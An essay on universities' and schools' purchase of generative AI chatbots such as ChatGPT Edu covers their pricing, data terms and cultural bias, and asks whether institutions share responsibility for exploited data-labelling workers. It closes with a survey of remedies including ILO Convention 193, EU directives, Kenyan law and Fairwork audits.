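OpenAI's low price makes it expensive for CSU to switch to another supplier. The closest competing offer was $8.00 per user a month. For 675,000 users that would cost $64.8 million a year, almost $52 million more than CSU pays OpenAI. The difference is more than a third of the $144 million in budget cuts that CSU faces. Buying the rival product only for people who use it would still cost about $30 million a year if they made up 47 per cent of users.

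CSU may have got so low a price because a customer with half a million users can bargain hard, especially when several AI companies want its business. OpenAI may also accept little money now because students who get used to ChatGPT may later pay for it or ask their employers to. Under the new contract, recent graduates keep their access for a year, according to SJSU, CSU's San José campus. That helps those looking for work and keeps them using ChatGPT until they may have a salary. In the first contract, OpenAI certified that it does not sell anything in California as a "loss leader", a product priced low to attract other business. The clause appears among general declarations on matters such as tax and recycling, so it is weak evidence about OpenAI's costs.

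The risk is greatest when a contract ends. If OpenAI asked UC in December 2027 to pay CSU's current rate, UC's annual bill would rise from $1.2 million to about $11 million. UC could refuse, and it would probably have fewer courses and tools to rebuild after one year than after five. So far, however, price changes have favoured customers.

People who buy their own subscriptions get no such discount. In *Generative AI and Digital Neocolonialism in Global Education*, Nyaaba, Wright and Choi (2024) write that the advanced versions of ChatGPT and Gemini cost about $20 a month, more than an average teacher or parent in most developing countries can afford. That is more than twelve times what CSU pays per user. The individual subscription may include more, but a teacher in rural Ghana has nobody to negotiate a cheaper version for them.

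### Control of student data

CSU's contract protects students better than a personal account might. It bars OpenAI from training models on what users type or the answers they receive. When the contract ends, CSU can export its data, and OpenAI must delete its copies within 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. Nik Janos and Zach Justus, professors at CSU's Chico campus, argue that students and staff would have less privacy without such a product, since many would go on using chatbots anyway.

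Under the main agreement, OpenAI may not use customers' content to improve its services unless CSU explicitly agrees. But an annex lets it use information derived from personal data for this purpose once nobody can identify the individuals or the university from it. The annex takes precedence where the two conflict, though OpenAI could argue that they do not, because such information is no longer CSU's content. Even so, students who have heard that OpenAI does not learn from university accounts may not expect it to use this information.

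How much data the supplier handles also depends on what staff connect to the chatbot. UC's head office allows ChatGPT to process three of its four classes of data and requires staff to get approval for the fourth, the most sensitive. Once staff connect email and shared files too, the supplier may process a good part of an office's records. This makes a security failure more serious, whatever the contract forbids. Three days before UC announced its agreement, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had endangered the public by failing to secure its models.

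A large buyer has some means of checking on its supplier. CSU, for example, can ask for security reports and, where the law requires it, send in an independent auditor at its own expense. Nyaaba and colleagues worry that technology companies will exploit records of pupils' learning and results without benefiting the pupils' communities, though they give no example of a company doing so. The concern is reasonable for schools that accept a company's standard terms, because these schools are unlikely to have CSU's contractual protections or the lawyers to enforce them.

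### Curriculum and teacher training

Neither Californian agreement requires anybody to teach with AI, and lecturers at both universities decide whether to use it in their courses. The agreements can therefore influence teaching only indirectly, through the supplier's training material, the product's features and the expectations of students who have free access to it.

*Cancel ChatGPT Edu. Invest in Humans*, an Action Network petition against CSU's contract, objects that ChatGPT Edu is a general-purpose chatbot not designed for education. If so, lecturers have to adapt their teaching to a product made for other purposes. Martha Kenney, a professor at San Francisco State, says that such chatbots suit universities badly because academic work depends on reliable evidence and cited sources. Taiyo Inoue, who teaches mathematics at another CSU campus, replies that problems such as false answers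 are a reason for lecturers to be involved, and that the agreement gives the university a chance to shape AI in education. CSU has had at least a small influence, since it plans to put its own mental health notices into the product.

Research may be more exposed to this dependence than teaching. Marciniak warns that free cloud computing credits from large companies can steer academics towards topics that suit those companies' systems, and can make results harder for others to reproduce. He does not measure these effects. Comparing what academics studied before and after they received the credits would provide better evidence.

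Teachers can also take on a chatbot's assumptions when they ask it to plan their lessons. Nyaaba and colleagues asked ChatGPT for an introductory lesson on environmental science. The plan was well organised, but it assumed that pupils had their own computers or tablets, which many public schools in developing countries lack. A teacher would notice this at once and could ask for a lesson that doesn't need these devices. Assumptions about which examples to use, or how a good lesson should proceed, are harder to notice.

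### Languages, traditions and digital neocolonialism

Nyaaba and colleagues call it "digital neocolonialism" when control of generative AI and its data is "concentrated in the hands of a few, predominantly Western, corporations or countries". They argue that such control can reproduce the economic and cultural dominance of colonial rule. They apply the idea to education by running short tests on ChatGPT and Gemini, using simple questions that an untrained teacher or pupil might ask.

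When the researchers asked what seasons there are in a year, both chatbots listed four, although West Africa, Southeast Asia and Central America generally have two. The chatbots also could not translate "God is good" into Gurune, a language of northern Ghana, or "weather" into Brahui, which is spoken in Pakistan. Pictures of transport in the United States and in Balochistan, a Pakistani province, exaggerated the contrast between the two places.

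These tests show that the problem exists but not how common it is. The paper describes only a handful of questions put to models from 2024, and newer models may do better. It also doesn't report how often the chatbots gave answers that suited non-Western pupils. The failure in Gurune is more serious than the answer about seasons, because a pupil can ask a more specific question about the weather in Ghana, but rewording won't help if the model barely works in the pupil's language. The OECD found that models work much less well in many languages than in English, which suggests that this weakness is general.

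The definition also combines two problems that may have different causes. Fifty competing companies would probably all list four seasons if they trained their models on the same English-language web pages, while a monopolist could choose to pay for good data in Gurune. Concentration does matter if a few firms decide which languages are worth the expense, because a small language offers them few paying customers. But breaking up those firms would not make Gurune more profitable. "Predominantly Western" also describes the market less accurately now that Chinese developers produce so many of the leading models.

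UNESCO had linked the two problems in September 2023, in guidance on generative AI in education that Holmes wrote with Fengchun Miao. They warned that most countries could not get the computing power and data needed to build the models, and that the models would reflect the values of the places their training data came from. What the guidance says about who can build a model is now mainly of historical interest, because it came out before the cheap open-weight models from China. The guidance also recommended a minimum age of 13 for using such tools in class. In 2024 UNESCO added frameworks of the AI skills students and teachers should have, including ethics as well as technical knowledge.

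Nyaaba and colleagues propose involving local people in designing AI systems, and teaching pupils and teachers to recognise bias and write better prompts. Better prompts cost almost nothing, but relying on them means that the people the product serves worst have to correct it. Involving local people in design could do more if developers have a reason to listen to them.

### What schools gain

Schools with too few teachers may find these drawbacks worth accepting. De Simone and colleagues' World Bank paper *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* describes a randomised trial in Nigeria of a six-week programme in which secondary pupils practised English with Microsoft's Copilot, then based on GPT-4. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations compared with pupils who did not take part, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class past about nine in every hundred classmates. The programme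 also gave pupils extra lessons with teachers present, so the chatbot may not account for the whole gain. Still, a large American company's product appears to have helped pupils in a poor country, and refusing it on principle would mean giving up that help.

Translation can help in a similar way, by giving pupils textbooks and explanations in a language they read well. It helps least for speakers of languages such as Gurune, who already have the fewest materials.

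Institutions can also avoid depending on a single firm by using several. UCLA's students now have access to both ChatGPT and Gemini. CSU has agreements with Google, Adobe and IBM, and plans to evaluate more suppliers. If one product becomes expensive or unreliable, people who already know another can switch easily. Institutions would still depend on a small group of large companies, but those companies would have to compete for them. Prices are falling and the leading models change every few months, so a school that can switch suppliers may benefit more than one committed to a system it built itself.

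### Alternatives and their costs

Some in California were also interested in doing without companies like OpenAI the week that UC announced its agreement with the firm. LAist's *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026) reports that UC and the state's community colleges are discussing whether to expand their own alternatives, to save money and avoid risks to their data.

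Whether a local system would save a university money depends on the commercial price used for comparison. For 20,000 users, UC Davis's staff rate would cost $2.88 million a year, which could pay for machines, electricity and several engineers. CSU's rate would cost $384,000, and UC's new rate about $42,000, less than one engineer's salary. A local system that looked sensible in 2025 could therefore look wasteful in 2026, even if its own costs had not changed. If the university closed it and the commercial price then rose, the university would have to start again.

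Sharing a system reduces the cost per user. Suppose the machines and staff cost $3 million a year before anybody asks a question. A university with 20,000 users would pay $150 per user, while a consortium with 500,000 would pay $6. The real saving would be smaller, because more users need more machines. But beyond that fixed cost, the operators of a local system pay only for the questions people ask, whereas CSU pays for every licence, including those nobody activates.

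The hardware needed also depends on the model. Loading DeepSeek's V3 takes at least nine large accelerators. Apertus, an open model that Swiss public institutions released in September 2025, has a version with 70 billion weights, which would fit on one or two accelerators at one byte per weight. Its developers trained it on more than 1,000 languages. Public funding can pay for languages that a company might consider unprofitable, but a model of this size will usually be less capable than the best commercial ones, and taxpayers would have to keep paying for new versions.

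CSU's first contract barred it from using ChatGPT's answers to develop models that compete with OpenAI's products, apart from some uses such as sorting and classifying data. Developers often save money by training a small model on a large one's answers. Under these terms, a university planning its own tutor would need to get its training examples elsewhere.

Shared purchasing is the easiest alternative to arrange because it requires no new technology. Institutions that buy together can also ask for better terms on data and, potentially, on the treatment of data workers. The main drawback is dependence on a single supplier. In California, buying together gave UC a far lower price per person than UC Davis paid alone, but it put more than half a million people on one company's product. A consortium that negotiated with two or three suppliers and let each campus choose would probably pay somewhat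 more but find it easier to leave a supplier.

In September 2026 the two largest American school districts announced bans on student use of generative AI, Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for pupils of all ages. Such bans keep lessons from depending on one company's chatbot and give districts time to compare products. They also remove any help chatbots provide in class, and pupils can still open a free account at home, where no school contract protects their data.

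## Whether schools, teachers and students share responsibility

School districts that ban chatbots and universities that buy them for everyone are both making a choice for other people. Even if AI companies wrong their data workers, customers such as schools do not necessarily do wrong, because they neither hire the workers nor set their pay. Philosophers have proposed four ways customers might share responsibility: by helping to cause the wrong when they pay for the product, by taking part in it, by benefiting from it, or by belonging to the wider economic system that produces it.

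These theories have different implications for a student whose lecturer requires a chatbot for an assignment, a teacher who chooses one for a class, and a university that buys 100,000 licences. At California State University's latest price of $1.60 per user a month, those licences would cost $1.92 million a year.

### Paying for the product

The usual way to assign responsibility for a harm is to find somebody to blame. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2005) calls this the liability model. People are liable if their actions helped to cause the harm and they acted voluntarily, with adequate knowledge. Coercion or excusable ignorance usually reduces or removes their liability.

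Young, a political philosopher, thought this model could be used to condemn an abusive factory manager but not to hold ordinary shoppers responsible. Her example is the American retailer J.C. Penney, which bought clothes through an American importer. The importer sent the specifications to a Philippine exporter, the exporter hired a contractor, and the contractor organised factories and people sewing at home. Nobody could trace a particular worker's low wage to a particular shopper. The chain from a university through an AI developer and its vendors to a data worker can be just as long.

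Barry and Macdonald, in *How should we conceive of individual consumer responsibility to address labour injustices?*, reply that liability does not require so direct a link. Suppose ten people push a rock down a hill and it crushes a car, though any five could have moved it. No single person's push was necessary, but all ten can owe the owner compensation. In Barry and Macdonald's view, people are liable if they could reasonably have foreseen the harm and could have avoided contributing to it without great sacrifice. Customers may also have to find out what they are contributing to, as clothing companies did after years of saying that their supply chains were too complicated to monitor.

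The university fits this description best. It pays the supplier, has staff who can question the supplier, and can hardly claim ignorance. Teachers may contribute too, but they often don't control the budget. Many students pay nothing. *Assessing Student Adoption of Generative Artificial Intelligence across Engineering Education* (Ovi, Fierro and Smith, 2025) reports a survey at the Colorado School of Mines in which only 10 of the 140 students who answered a question about payment had a current subscription. Free users may still help a company by giving it data or becoming paying customers later, but that contribution is smaller and less certain.

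Even when a wrong is large, each customer who shares liability for it may owe little. Barry and Macdonald mention a proposal by the legal scholar Gunther Teubner to divide liability within a business network according to each participant's share. Suppose we extend this to customers, and that a developer earns $20 billion a year and would need another $200 million to pay its data workers fairly. A university that provides $1.92 million of the developer's income would owe $19,200 a year, or about 19 cents per licence. These revenue and wage figures are invented for illustration.

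### Taking part and benefiting

Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people are accountable for a wrong when they intentionally take part in the joint activity that produces it, even if their own part makes no difference. One of his examples is the 1945 bombing of Dresden, in which no single airman's contribution determined whether the city was destroyed. His account avoids having to trace causes, but it fits chatbot users poorly. A student who asks for help with an essay or a teacher who plans a lesson with a chatbot does not intend to take part in labelling data. A university that trains its staff on a supplier's product and lends its name to the partnership does join a common project, but the project is to spread the product, not to run the labelling.

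Kutz extended his theory to harms that people cause together without a common plan, such as climate change. The extended theory would cover chatbot users, but also nearly everyone who buys from a large company.

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), treat complicity as a contribution to somebody else's wrong. In their account, how serious complicity is depends on how bad the wrong is, how freely and knowingly the person contributed, how much the contribution mattered, and whether the person shared the wrongdoer's purpose. A university contributes more than a student and usually does so more freely. Presumably neither wants moderators to suffer or labellers to go unpaid, so even the university is much less culpable than a company that imposes those conditions to save money.

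A person can also benefit from a wrong without having contributed to it. Daniel Butt argued in *On Benefiting from Injustice* (2007) that people who sincerely condemn an injustice should not be content to keep what they gained from it while its victims remain uncompensated. This argument could apply even to a student who pays nothing for a chatbot and never wanted it.

The relevant benefit is what the student gains from the injustice, which may be much less than the value of the chatbot. If fair wages would have added one cent to the cost of a student's account, underpayment saved one cent, which the supplier may have kept. Safety filters provide a clearer benefit, because they shield pupils from the kind of text that workers in Nairobi had to read. A pupil can hardly return that benefit, but a university could support better treatment for the workers who provided it.

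### Responsibility without blame

Under Young's alternative, the social connection model, everyone who contributes to the processes that produce an injustice shares responsibility for changing them, even if they followed the accepted rules and deserve no blame. In *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2003), Young adds that people have considerable discretion in how they meet this responsibility. But they can meet it only by acting with others, because nobody can reform an industry alone.

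Carnegie Council's *Responsibility and Global Labor Justice* (2004) summarises a talk in which Young suggested four considerations for deciding how much each person should do. Power is the capacity to influence the process, and privilege is an advantage gained from it. Interest means having something to gain from change, which is why Young thought the workers themselves share responsibility. Collective ability means belonging to a group that can organise people.

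| | Student told to use a chatbot | Teacher who chooses one | University buying 100,000 licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Can ask for another task | Can change the tool or the task | Can question and bargain with suppliers |
| Privilege | Free help with study | Time saved | Cheap access for everyone |
| Interest | May do data work after graduating | May see AI weaken teachers' own conditions | Wants a reliable supplier and a good reputation |
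| Collective ability | Student unions and campaigns | Teachers' unions and professional bodies | Groups of institutions that buy together |

The university has the most power, but students may have more collective ability than their individual positions suggest. Young's example was the anti-sweatshop movement, which pressed universities to take responsibility for how factories made clothes bearing the universities' names. In *Individuals as Agents of Justice*, McKeown develops this part of Young's theory and argues that individuals meet their responsibility by taking part in global civil society.

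Young anticipated the objection that her theory makes nearly everyone responsible for nearly everything. She answered that widespread, long-lasting violations of basic rights should take priority over lesser injustices. This helps people choose between causes but still leaves them with a great many. Barry and Macdonald prefer a liability model partly because it limits people's obligations and leaves them free to pursue other worthwhile activities.

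Gunnemyr (2020), in *Why the Social Connection Model Fails*, separates who is responsible from what they should do. Young based responsibility on participation, which Gunnemyr argues is neither necessary nor sufficient. His objection is persuasive in education. A university that has never bought a chatbot might employ labour lawyers who could help moderators, while a student who has to use one may be unable to do anything useful. Young's four considerations are therefore better used to identify who can help than to prove that every user must.

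### When use is compulsory

Under the liability model, a student who would fail an assignment without using a chatbot has a good excuse, because the use is not fully voluntary. How good the excuse is depends on the alternatives. Refusing is easy if the lecturer readily offers another task, but may be far too much to expect if the student risks losing a scholarship. A student who has a real alternative and still chooses the chatbot is in much the same position as the teacher who chose one freely.

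An institution that requires people to use a product bears more responsibility than one that only offers it. A university that offers 100,000 chatbot licences can say that each person decided whether to use one, but it cannot say this if it makes the chatbot part of a compulsory course. The requirement also makes students who object to the product act against their consciences, which may wrong them whatever happens to the data workers. Teachers whose school requires them to use a product have the same excuse as students who are required to use one, and responsibility shifts to the managers who made the rule.

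A university under pressure from budget cuts, employers and students who expect AI can still ask its present supplier about working conditions, or let students opt out. The pressure can be real, and a large discount can make it expensive to switch suppliers. But a university may also use the pressure as an excuse. Young found similar excuses throughout the clothing industry, where factory owners blamed competitors and demanding buyers.

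People also claim necessity to excuse choices they could have made differently. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026) studied 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States who were looking for jobs. Many who applied to companies whose conduct troubled them said they needed the money or could not avoid unethical employers. This excuse is strong for one respondent who feared becoming homeless, but weaker for someone with several good offers.

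### Whether one user makes a difference

Young accepted that one shopper's boycott would not improve conditions in sweatshops. Similarly, one person who stops using a chatbot is unlikely to change how many data labels its developer buys. If so, it is hard to base a duty to stop on the good that stopping would do.

The usual reply is that a small chance of a large effect still matters. The philosopher Shelly Kagan gives the example of a butcher who orders chickens in batches. Most purchases change nothing, but one triggers an order for a whole batch. Customers cannot tell which purchase will trigger the order, so each should consider the average effect of a purchase.

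Suppose that every 10,000th chatbot subscription leads the developer to buy another 5,000 hours of labelling. A subscriber who does not know the current total has a 1 in 10,000 chance of triggering the purchase. The expected effect is

(1 / 10,000) × 5,000 hours = 0.5 hours.

If the work pays $1 an hour less than it should, the subscriber adds 50 cents to the total underpayment on average. A university that buys 100,000 subscriptions crosses the threshold exactly ten times, so it is certain to trigger 50,000 hours of work.

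Mark Budolfson, another philosopher, argues that stocks and waste along a real supply chain can absorb a small change in demand, so one customer's chance of affecting production may be far below the average. AI developers also plan their labelling around the next model and may pay for it with investors' money, so a few thousand cancellations might change nothing. If only one subscription in a million triggered the 5,000-hour purchase, each subscriber's expected effect would fall from half an hour to 18 seconds. The university would then have a 10 per cent chance of triggering the purchase, an expected effect of 500 hours.

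Labelling differs from sewing in another way that weakens the reply. Somebody has to sew another shirt for each additional buyer, but the same rankings can train a model that serves millions of people. Moderation probably grows more with use, because more conversations can mean more material to review, but an individual student's effect on the amount of data work is probably still very small. The university's purchase is more likely to matter, and the university can also influence the supplier in ways that don't depend on volume, such as asking for information or setting an example for other buyers.

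### Demand also provides jobs

A larger effect is not necessarily worse. The 50,000 hours of labelling in the example are about a year of full-time work for 25 people. If those jobs are better than the workers' alternatives, a university that cancels its subscriptions may hurt the people it wants to help. Many of Sama's workers in Nairobi faced redundancy when Meta ended its contract. Young noted that anti-sweatshop activists rarely called for factories to close, since others were likely to open elsewhere.

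The warning that a boycott could cost workers their jobs applies much more to institutions than to individuals. If one student's subscription has almost no effect on demand for data labelling, cancelling it will neither improve working conditions nor put anybody out of work. Opponents of a boycott cannot consistently call it both pointless and harmful to workers, unless they mean that thousands of students would cancel together.

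Some work is bad enough that less of it would be an improvement, such as reviewing violent footage when the employer hid this part of the job from recruits. In most other cases, a customer who cares about data workers has reason to ask a supplier for better conditions before leaving it. Switching to a supplier with better conditions may also improve the industry, but the new jobs may go to different people.

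### Refusal, conditions or ordinary use

*An open letter from educators who refuse the call to adopt GenAI* (July 2025) had 1,467 signatures at the latest available count, 1,302 of them verified by the hosting site. It lists exploitative labour first among the harms, but most of the letter concerns learning, wellbeing and people's control over their own lives. The signatories pledge not to use generative AI for marking, feedback or course design, and not to promote institutional products built on models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

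The letter's signatories ask institutions to respect their right to refuse AI, and promise to respect the same right for students. They do not ask governments to ban it. Furze (2025), in *The Right to Resist*, defends the letter on this ground against critics who consider it a backward attempt at a ban. Such a right would protect teachers who object without requiring their colleagues to agree with them.

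Other academics address their objections to universities. In *Against the Uncritical Adoption of 'AI' Technologies in Academia*, Guest, Suarez and colleagues compare the acceptance of AI companies' claims with academia's past acceptance of the tobacco and petroleum industries' arguments. They want universities to counter AI marketing and reject the idea that everyone must adopt the technology. A Dutch *Open Letter* (2025) asks universities to reconsider direct financial relationships with AI companies. That would affect what institutions buy as well as what individuals use.

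*To Vibe Research or Not to Vibe Research?* (Karhu, Smolander and Kasurinen, 2026) describes a narrower refusal, in which 419 qualitative researchers rejected generative AI for research that relies on the researcher's own interpretation. They objected to the exploitation of workers in the Global South, among other things, but also argued that AI cannot create meaning and that understanding people is a human task. Better pay for data workers would therefore not change their minds. The same is probably true of many who signed the educators' letter.

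Refusing to use AI also has drawbacks. In *The indiscriminate adoption of AI threatens the foundations of academia*, Trotta (2026) describes a colleague who said AI let him do in a day what used to take three months. Trotta still argues for restraint because he believes academia should advance human understanding. A teacher in an understaffed school may lose more by refusing than a researcher who publishes less.

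Graham, Alyanak and Valente propose using AI while making demands on its suppliers. In *Reflection AI*, they suggest that teachers first look up the companies behind a tool, then look for alternatives if workers are paid below the minimum wage, do unpaid work or are poorly protected from disturbing material. They also say teachers should tell students which tools they use, and could ask students to investigate labellers' working conditions. Universities can go further by demanding evidence from suppliers.

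This position relies on the influence that customers have only while they stay, but it depends on suppliers believing that they might leave. Suppliers can easily ignore a teacher's complaint, but a university with a large contract has more influence, provided that a rival treats its workers better or could agree to do so. If every leading developer uses similar vendors, the threat to leave is much weaker, and universities would have to act together or accept less capable products.

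Others defend ordinary use of AI. Replication Index's *Against the “Against”* (2025), written with ChatGPT's help in reply to Guest and colleagues, objects that they treat all use of AI as uncritical. It argues that careful use can speed up learning, reduce inequality between researchers and sharpen critical thinking. Commenting on a similar critique, Downes argues that academics should defend values such as openness and inclusion directly instead of attacking AI. Neither argument addresses how companies treat data workers, but someone could accept both and leave that problem to regulators.

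There is a good case for dealing with exploitation through law, which can bind every supplier at once and spare teachers from having to investigate companies on other continents. Young notes that a legal minimum also protects decent employers from competitors who would undercut them. Karhu and colleagues cite Wheeler's argument that individual researchers cannot be expected to resist exploitation alone when a few companies govern the technology. But governments may be reluctant to act if they fear losing the work, and Kenya's recent amendments in effect protect the companies that outsource there.

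A university could combine these positions by buying a chatbot on conditions, letting staff and students refuse it, and supporting stronger labour laws. For institutions, the evidence about data workers favours this combination over an immediate boycott, which could remove jobs and would end the university's influence as a customer. Teachers who think chatbots damage learning have a separate reason to refuse them.

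### Phones, clothes and coffee

Someone who rejects chatbots because of exploited labour may still use a phone, wear cheap clothes and drink coffee. Barry and Macdonald mention campaigns against wrongful harm in producing all three. Critics of refusal can fairly ask why AI should be treated differently.

An objection to AI can be right even if the person making it takes less care over clothes and coffee. The inconsistency may equally mean that they should take more care over these too. Nobody can investigate every purchase, however, and under Young's theory people may concentrate on serious problems that they are well placed to change. A lecturer may have little influence over phone manufacturers but sit on the committee that chooses the university's chatbot. Avoiding a new tool before courses depend on it is also easier than giving up a phone that people need for work and family.

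The comparison is a bigger problem for people who treat labour conditions as sufficient reason to reject AI but never consider them elsewhere. They need to explain why data work is worse, or admit that they object to AI mainly for other reasons. Institutions have less excuse for inconsistency than individuals, because they can apply one rule to many purchases. Young describes a Milwaukee ordinance that required the city to buy staff clothing from manufacturers that met labour standards. A university with a similar rule for clothing would need a good reason to exempt software.

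### How often educators and students raise the issue

Surveys suggest that labour conditions get little attention in the debate about generative AI in education. In September 2024, Ovi and colleagues asked 862 students at the Colorado School of Mines to choose up to three main concerns about generative AI. The most common choice was misinformation (73 per cent), followed by dishonest use (54 per cent) and biased training data (34 per cent). Concentration of power was among the less common choices. Ovi and colleagues report no concerns about data workers, even among students' write-in answers.

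Surveys may also miss concerns that their questions leave out. *Understanding the Practices, Perceptions, and (Dis)Trust of Generative AI among Instructors* used six statements to measure distrust among 178 instructors at an American university. The statements covered accuracy, misinformation, declining skills, creativity, independent problem-solving and students' mental health. None concerned labour, although one instructor raised the exploitation of workers in a written answer.

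Research on computing education has a similar gap. *Navigating the Ethical and Societal Impacts of Generative AI* (Mak, Clear and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 293 papers and gave each one a single label for its main ethical theme. The labels included honesty, privacy, property rights, sustainability and the use of power, but not labour exploitation. Some papers with other labels may still have discussed data workers.

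Abdalla and colleagues asked computer science students about exploitative working conditions, giving forced labour and wage theft as examples. The questions were about possible employers rather than chatbots, and most respondents ranked pay, location and workplace culture above ethical issues. The sample is too small to represent computer science students generally, but the results suggest that telling students about data workers may not be enough to change what they do, especially when an ethical choice costs them money.

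## What could improve the conditions

Data workers' rights depend mostly on the country where they work, while the companies that pay for the work are usually based elsewhere. Laws can compel a company to act, but they rarely apply across borders. Audits and purchasing conditions can, but companies may refuse them. Most remedies therefore cover only part of the contracting chain.

### The convention on platform work

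The International Labour Organization adopted Convention 193, on platform work, in June 2026 by 406 votes to 8. The governments of the United States and New Zealand voted against it, according to Bot Populi. De Stefano (2026) goes through the main articles in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*. He assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, and some of his interpretations favour workers more than a government's might.

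Article 10 requires states to make sure workers receive all the pay due to them, on time and in full. Employees must also earn at least the minimum wage, if there is one. For self-employed workers, governments need only "give consideration" to a minimum. Since platforms usually treat data workers as self-employed, most data workers would have no wage floor unless their government went further. The word "due" also leaves a gap, because a platform whose terms let clients reject usable labels without paying can argue that it owes nothing for them. Article 10 does not require pay for time spent waiting for tasks either.

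Workers could still get the minimum wage by showing that they are in fact employees. Under Article 9, states are to classify workers mainly by how they actually work and get paid, so a platform that sets prices, monitors workers and can close their accounts could not rely on a contract that labels them independent. But the convention does not prohibit self-employment or prescribe a particular status (Eurofound, 2026).

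The safety rules cover everyone, whatever their status. Article 5 lets workers leave a situation they reasonably believe is an imminent and serious danger to life or health. De Stefano thinks this should protect online workers who face harmful content. The wording fits a delivery rider in a storm better than a content moderator, because trauma from violent footage can build up over months and the moderator may be unable to point to one dangerous clip. Article 4, which requires states to prevent occupational diseases, looks more useful for moderators. A government could rely on it to limit daily exposure or ban quotas that leave no time to recover.

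Platforms must also tell workers, before they start, about automated systems that monitor them or make decisions about their work. Under Article 15, workers can ask for a written explanation of an automated decision that seriously harms their access to work. They can also ask for a review, with "appropriate human involvement", if the system withholds money due to them or closes their account. This would help a worker whose account is closed overnight, but it does not clearly apply when a client personally rejects a task.

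Spain's experience suggests that workers need expert help to use such rights. Its law on delivery riders already requires companies to disclose the rules behind their algorithms, but Bot Populi reports that workers' representatives have made little use of it because neither unions nor labour inspectors can handle the technical detail.

The convention binds only states that ratify it, and comes into force 12 months after two states have ratified it. No ratification had been reported by early December 2026, so it is unlikely to apply anywhere before December 2027. In Mauritius, union leaders met the labour minister in September to press for ratification, according to BWI's *Mauritius*. The convention applies to platforms and workers operating in the ratifying state's territory, so ratification by Kenya would matter more to a data worker in Nairobi than ratification by France. Kenya's government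 may hesitate if it fears that clients would move the work to a country that has not ratified.

### Whether it covers outsourcing firms

Article 1 of the convention defines a platform broadly, but requires automated decision-making and work done "upon request of the recipient or requestor". Remotasks and Mechanical Turk easily fit this definition. Clickworker, through which people reach Microsoft's task site, might be a platform or an "intermediary", a company that supplies a platform worker's labour under contract or as part of a subcontracting chain. The convention would protect the worker in either case.

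An annotator employed by Sama is a harder case. Sama has its own annotation software and an automated system that sets daily targets, so a lawyer could argue that it organises work by automated means at its clients' request. But Sama also runs supervised shifts in its own offices under long contracts. If target-setting software made an employer a platform, many call centres and warehouses would be platforms too, which the governments that negotiated the treaty probably did not intend.

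The lawyer could instead treat the client as the platform and Sama as the intermediary. This argument is strongest where the client's own system assigns and tracks the tasks. Even then, the client receives the service itself, whereas the definition seems to describe a company that connects workers with somebody else.

Most employees of outsourcing firms therefore probably fall outside the convention unless national law brings them in. They would lose less from this than self-employed workers, because ordinary labour law already covers them. But it seldom gives them a claim against the client, and the rules on intermediaries might have helped with that.

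### European law

The European Union's Platform Work Directive has similar aims and stronger means of enforcement. If a platform controls the work, the law presumes that the worker is an employee unless the company proves otherwise. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) reports that, under the directive, only a human may decide to suspend or dismiss someone, and platforms must consult workers' representatives before changing their systems. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, and the European Commission estimates that one platform worker in five has the wrong legal status.

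Governments had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law. All but four missed the deadline, Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*. Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had passed their laws by the day before, and Lithuania appears to be the fourth. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not even published a draft. The EU's Court of Justice can fine governments for such delays, and last year it fined Germany €34 million for implementing a directive on whistle-blowers late.

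Earlier cases show that such rules can be costly for companies. Spain's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that riders for the delivery firm Glovo were employees, and the authorities are now seeking about €450 million from the company in contributions and fines. In August, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems. Both cases involve transport and delivery workers, who are easy to find and organise. A German who labels images at home would have the same rights under the directive but may not know any colleagues.

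The directive applies to work done in the EU, so it will not help a Kenyan who labels data for a German company. Subcontracting can also weaken it within the EU. Germany's upper house, the Bundesrat, has suggested that food-delivery platforms should have to employ their riders directly, and Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) agree in *Employees without Employers* that banning subcontracted labour would help. A similar rule for content moderation would have made Meta the employer of the moderators in Nairobi, but only Kenya could impose it there, and Meta could respond by moving the work.

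Another European law, the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, does reach suppliers abroad. It requires very large companies to look for human rights abuses among their suppliers and deal with them. In its 2024 form it covered European companies with more than 1,000 employees and a turnover above €450 million. Amendments adopted in early 2026 raised these thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion, and postponed the duties until July 2029. They also removed the EU-wide rule that let victims sue for damages, though national law may still allow it. Companies from outside the EU are covered if their turnover in the EU exceeds €1.5 billion, which should include Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Smaller AI developers will not be covered, even if they use the same vendors.

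### Kenyan law

Kenya could do more than anyone else for its data workers, but its recent legislation favours the clients of outsourcing firms. Fairwork (2025) warned that the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill 2024 could limit outsourcing firms' liability for labour abuses, and 35 workers linked to the Africa Tech Workers Movement challenged it in court. According to Otieno and colleagues, the amendments passed in August 2026 instead leave those firms liable but not their clients.

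If only the vendor is liable, clients could in theory still pay, because a vendor that expects to compensate traumatised workers would add the cost to its price. But a vendor that competes with cheaper rivals may leave the cost out and hope that nobody sues, and if its main client leaves, it may have no money when the claims arrive. Joint liability would avoid this problem by letting workers claim from either the vendor or the client.

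Ratifying Convention 193 might not change who is responsible for workers in Kenya. Article 24 requires states to divide responsibilities between platforms and intermediaries. De Stefano thinks the article is meant to stop responsibility from being lost in a chain of contracts, but Kenya could argue that it already complies by assigning every responsibility to the outsourcing firm.

### What an audit measures

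Fairwork scores outsourcing firms on five principles: pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Each is worth two points, the first for a basic standard, such as the minimum wage, and the second for a higher one, such as a living wage. A firm cannot earn the second point without the first. Fairwork examines documents, meets managers and interviews workers, and awards a point only if the evidence shows that the firm meets the standard.

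Sama invited Fairwork to assess its East African sites in 2023. Sama was already a certified B Corporation, a label for companies that meet social and environmental standards, but Fairwork at first found no evidence to award it any points. Sama then provided more evidence and made 24 changes or promises, which raised its score to five. The second assessment gave it three points.

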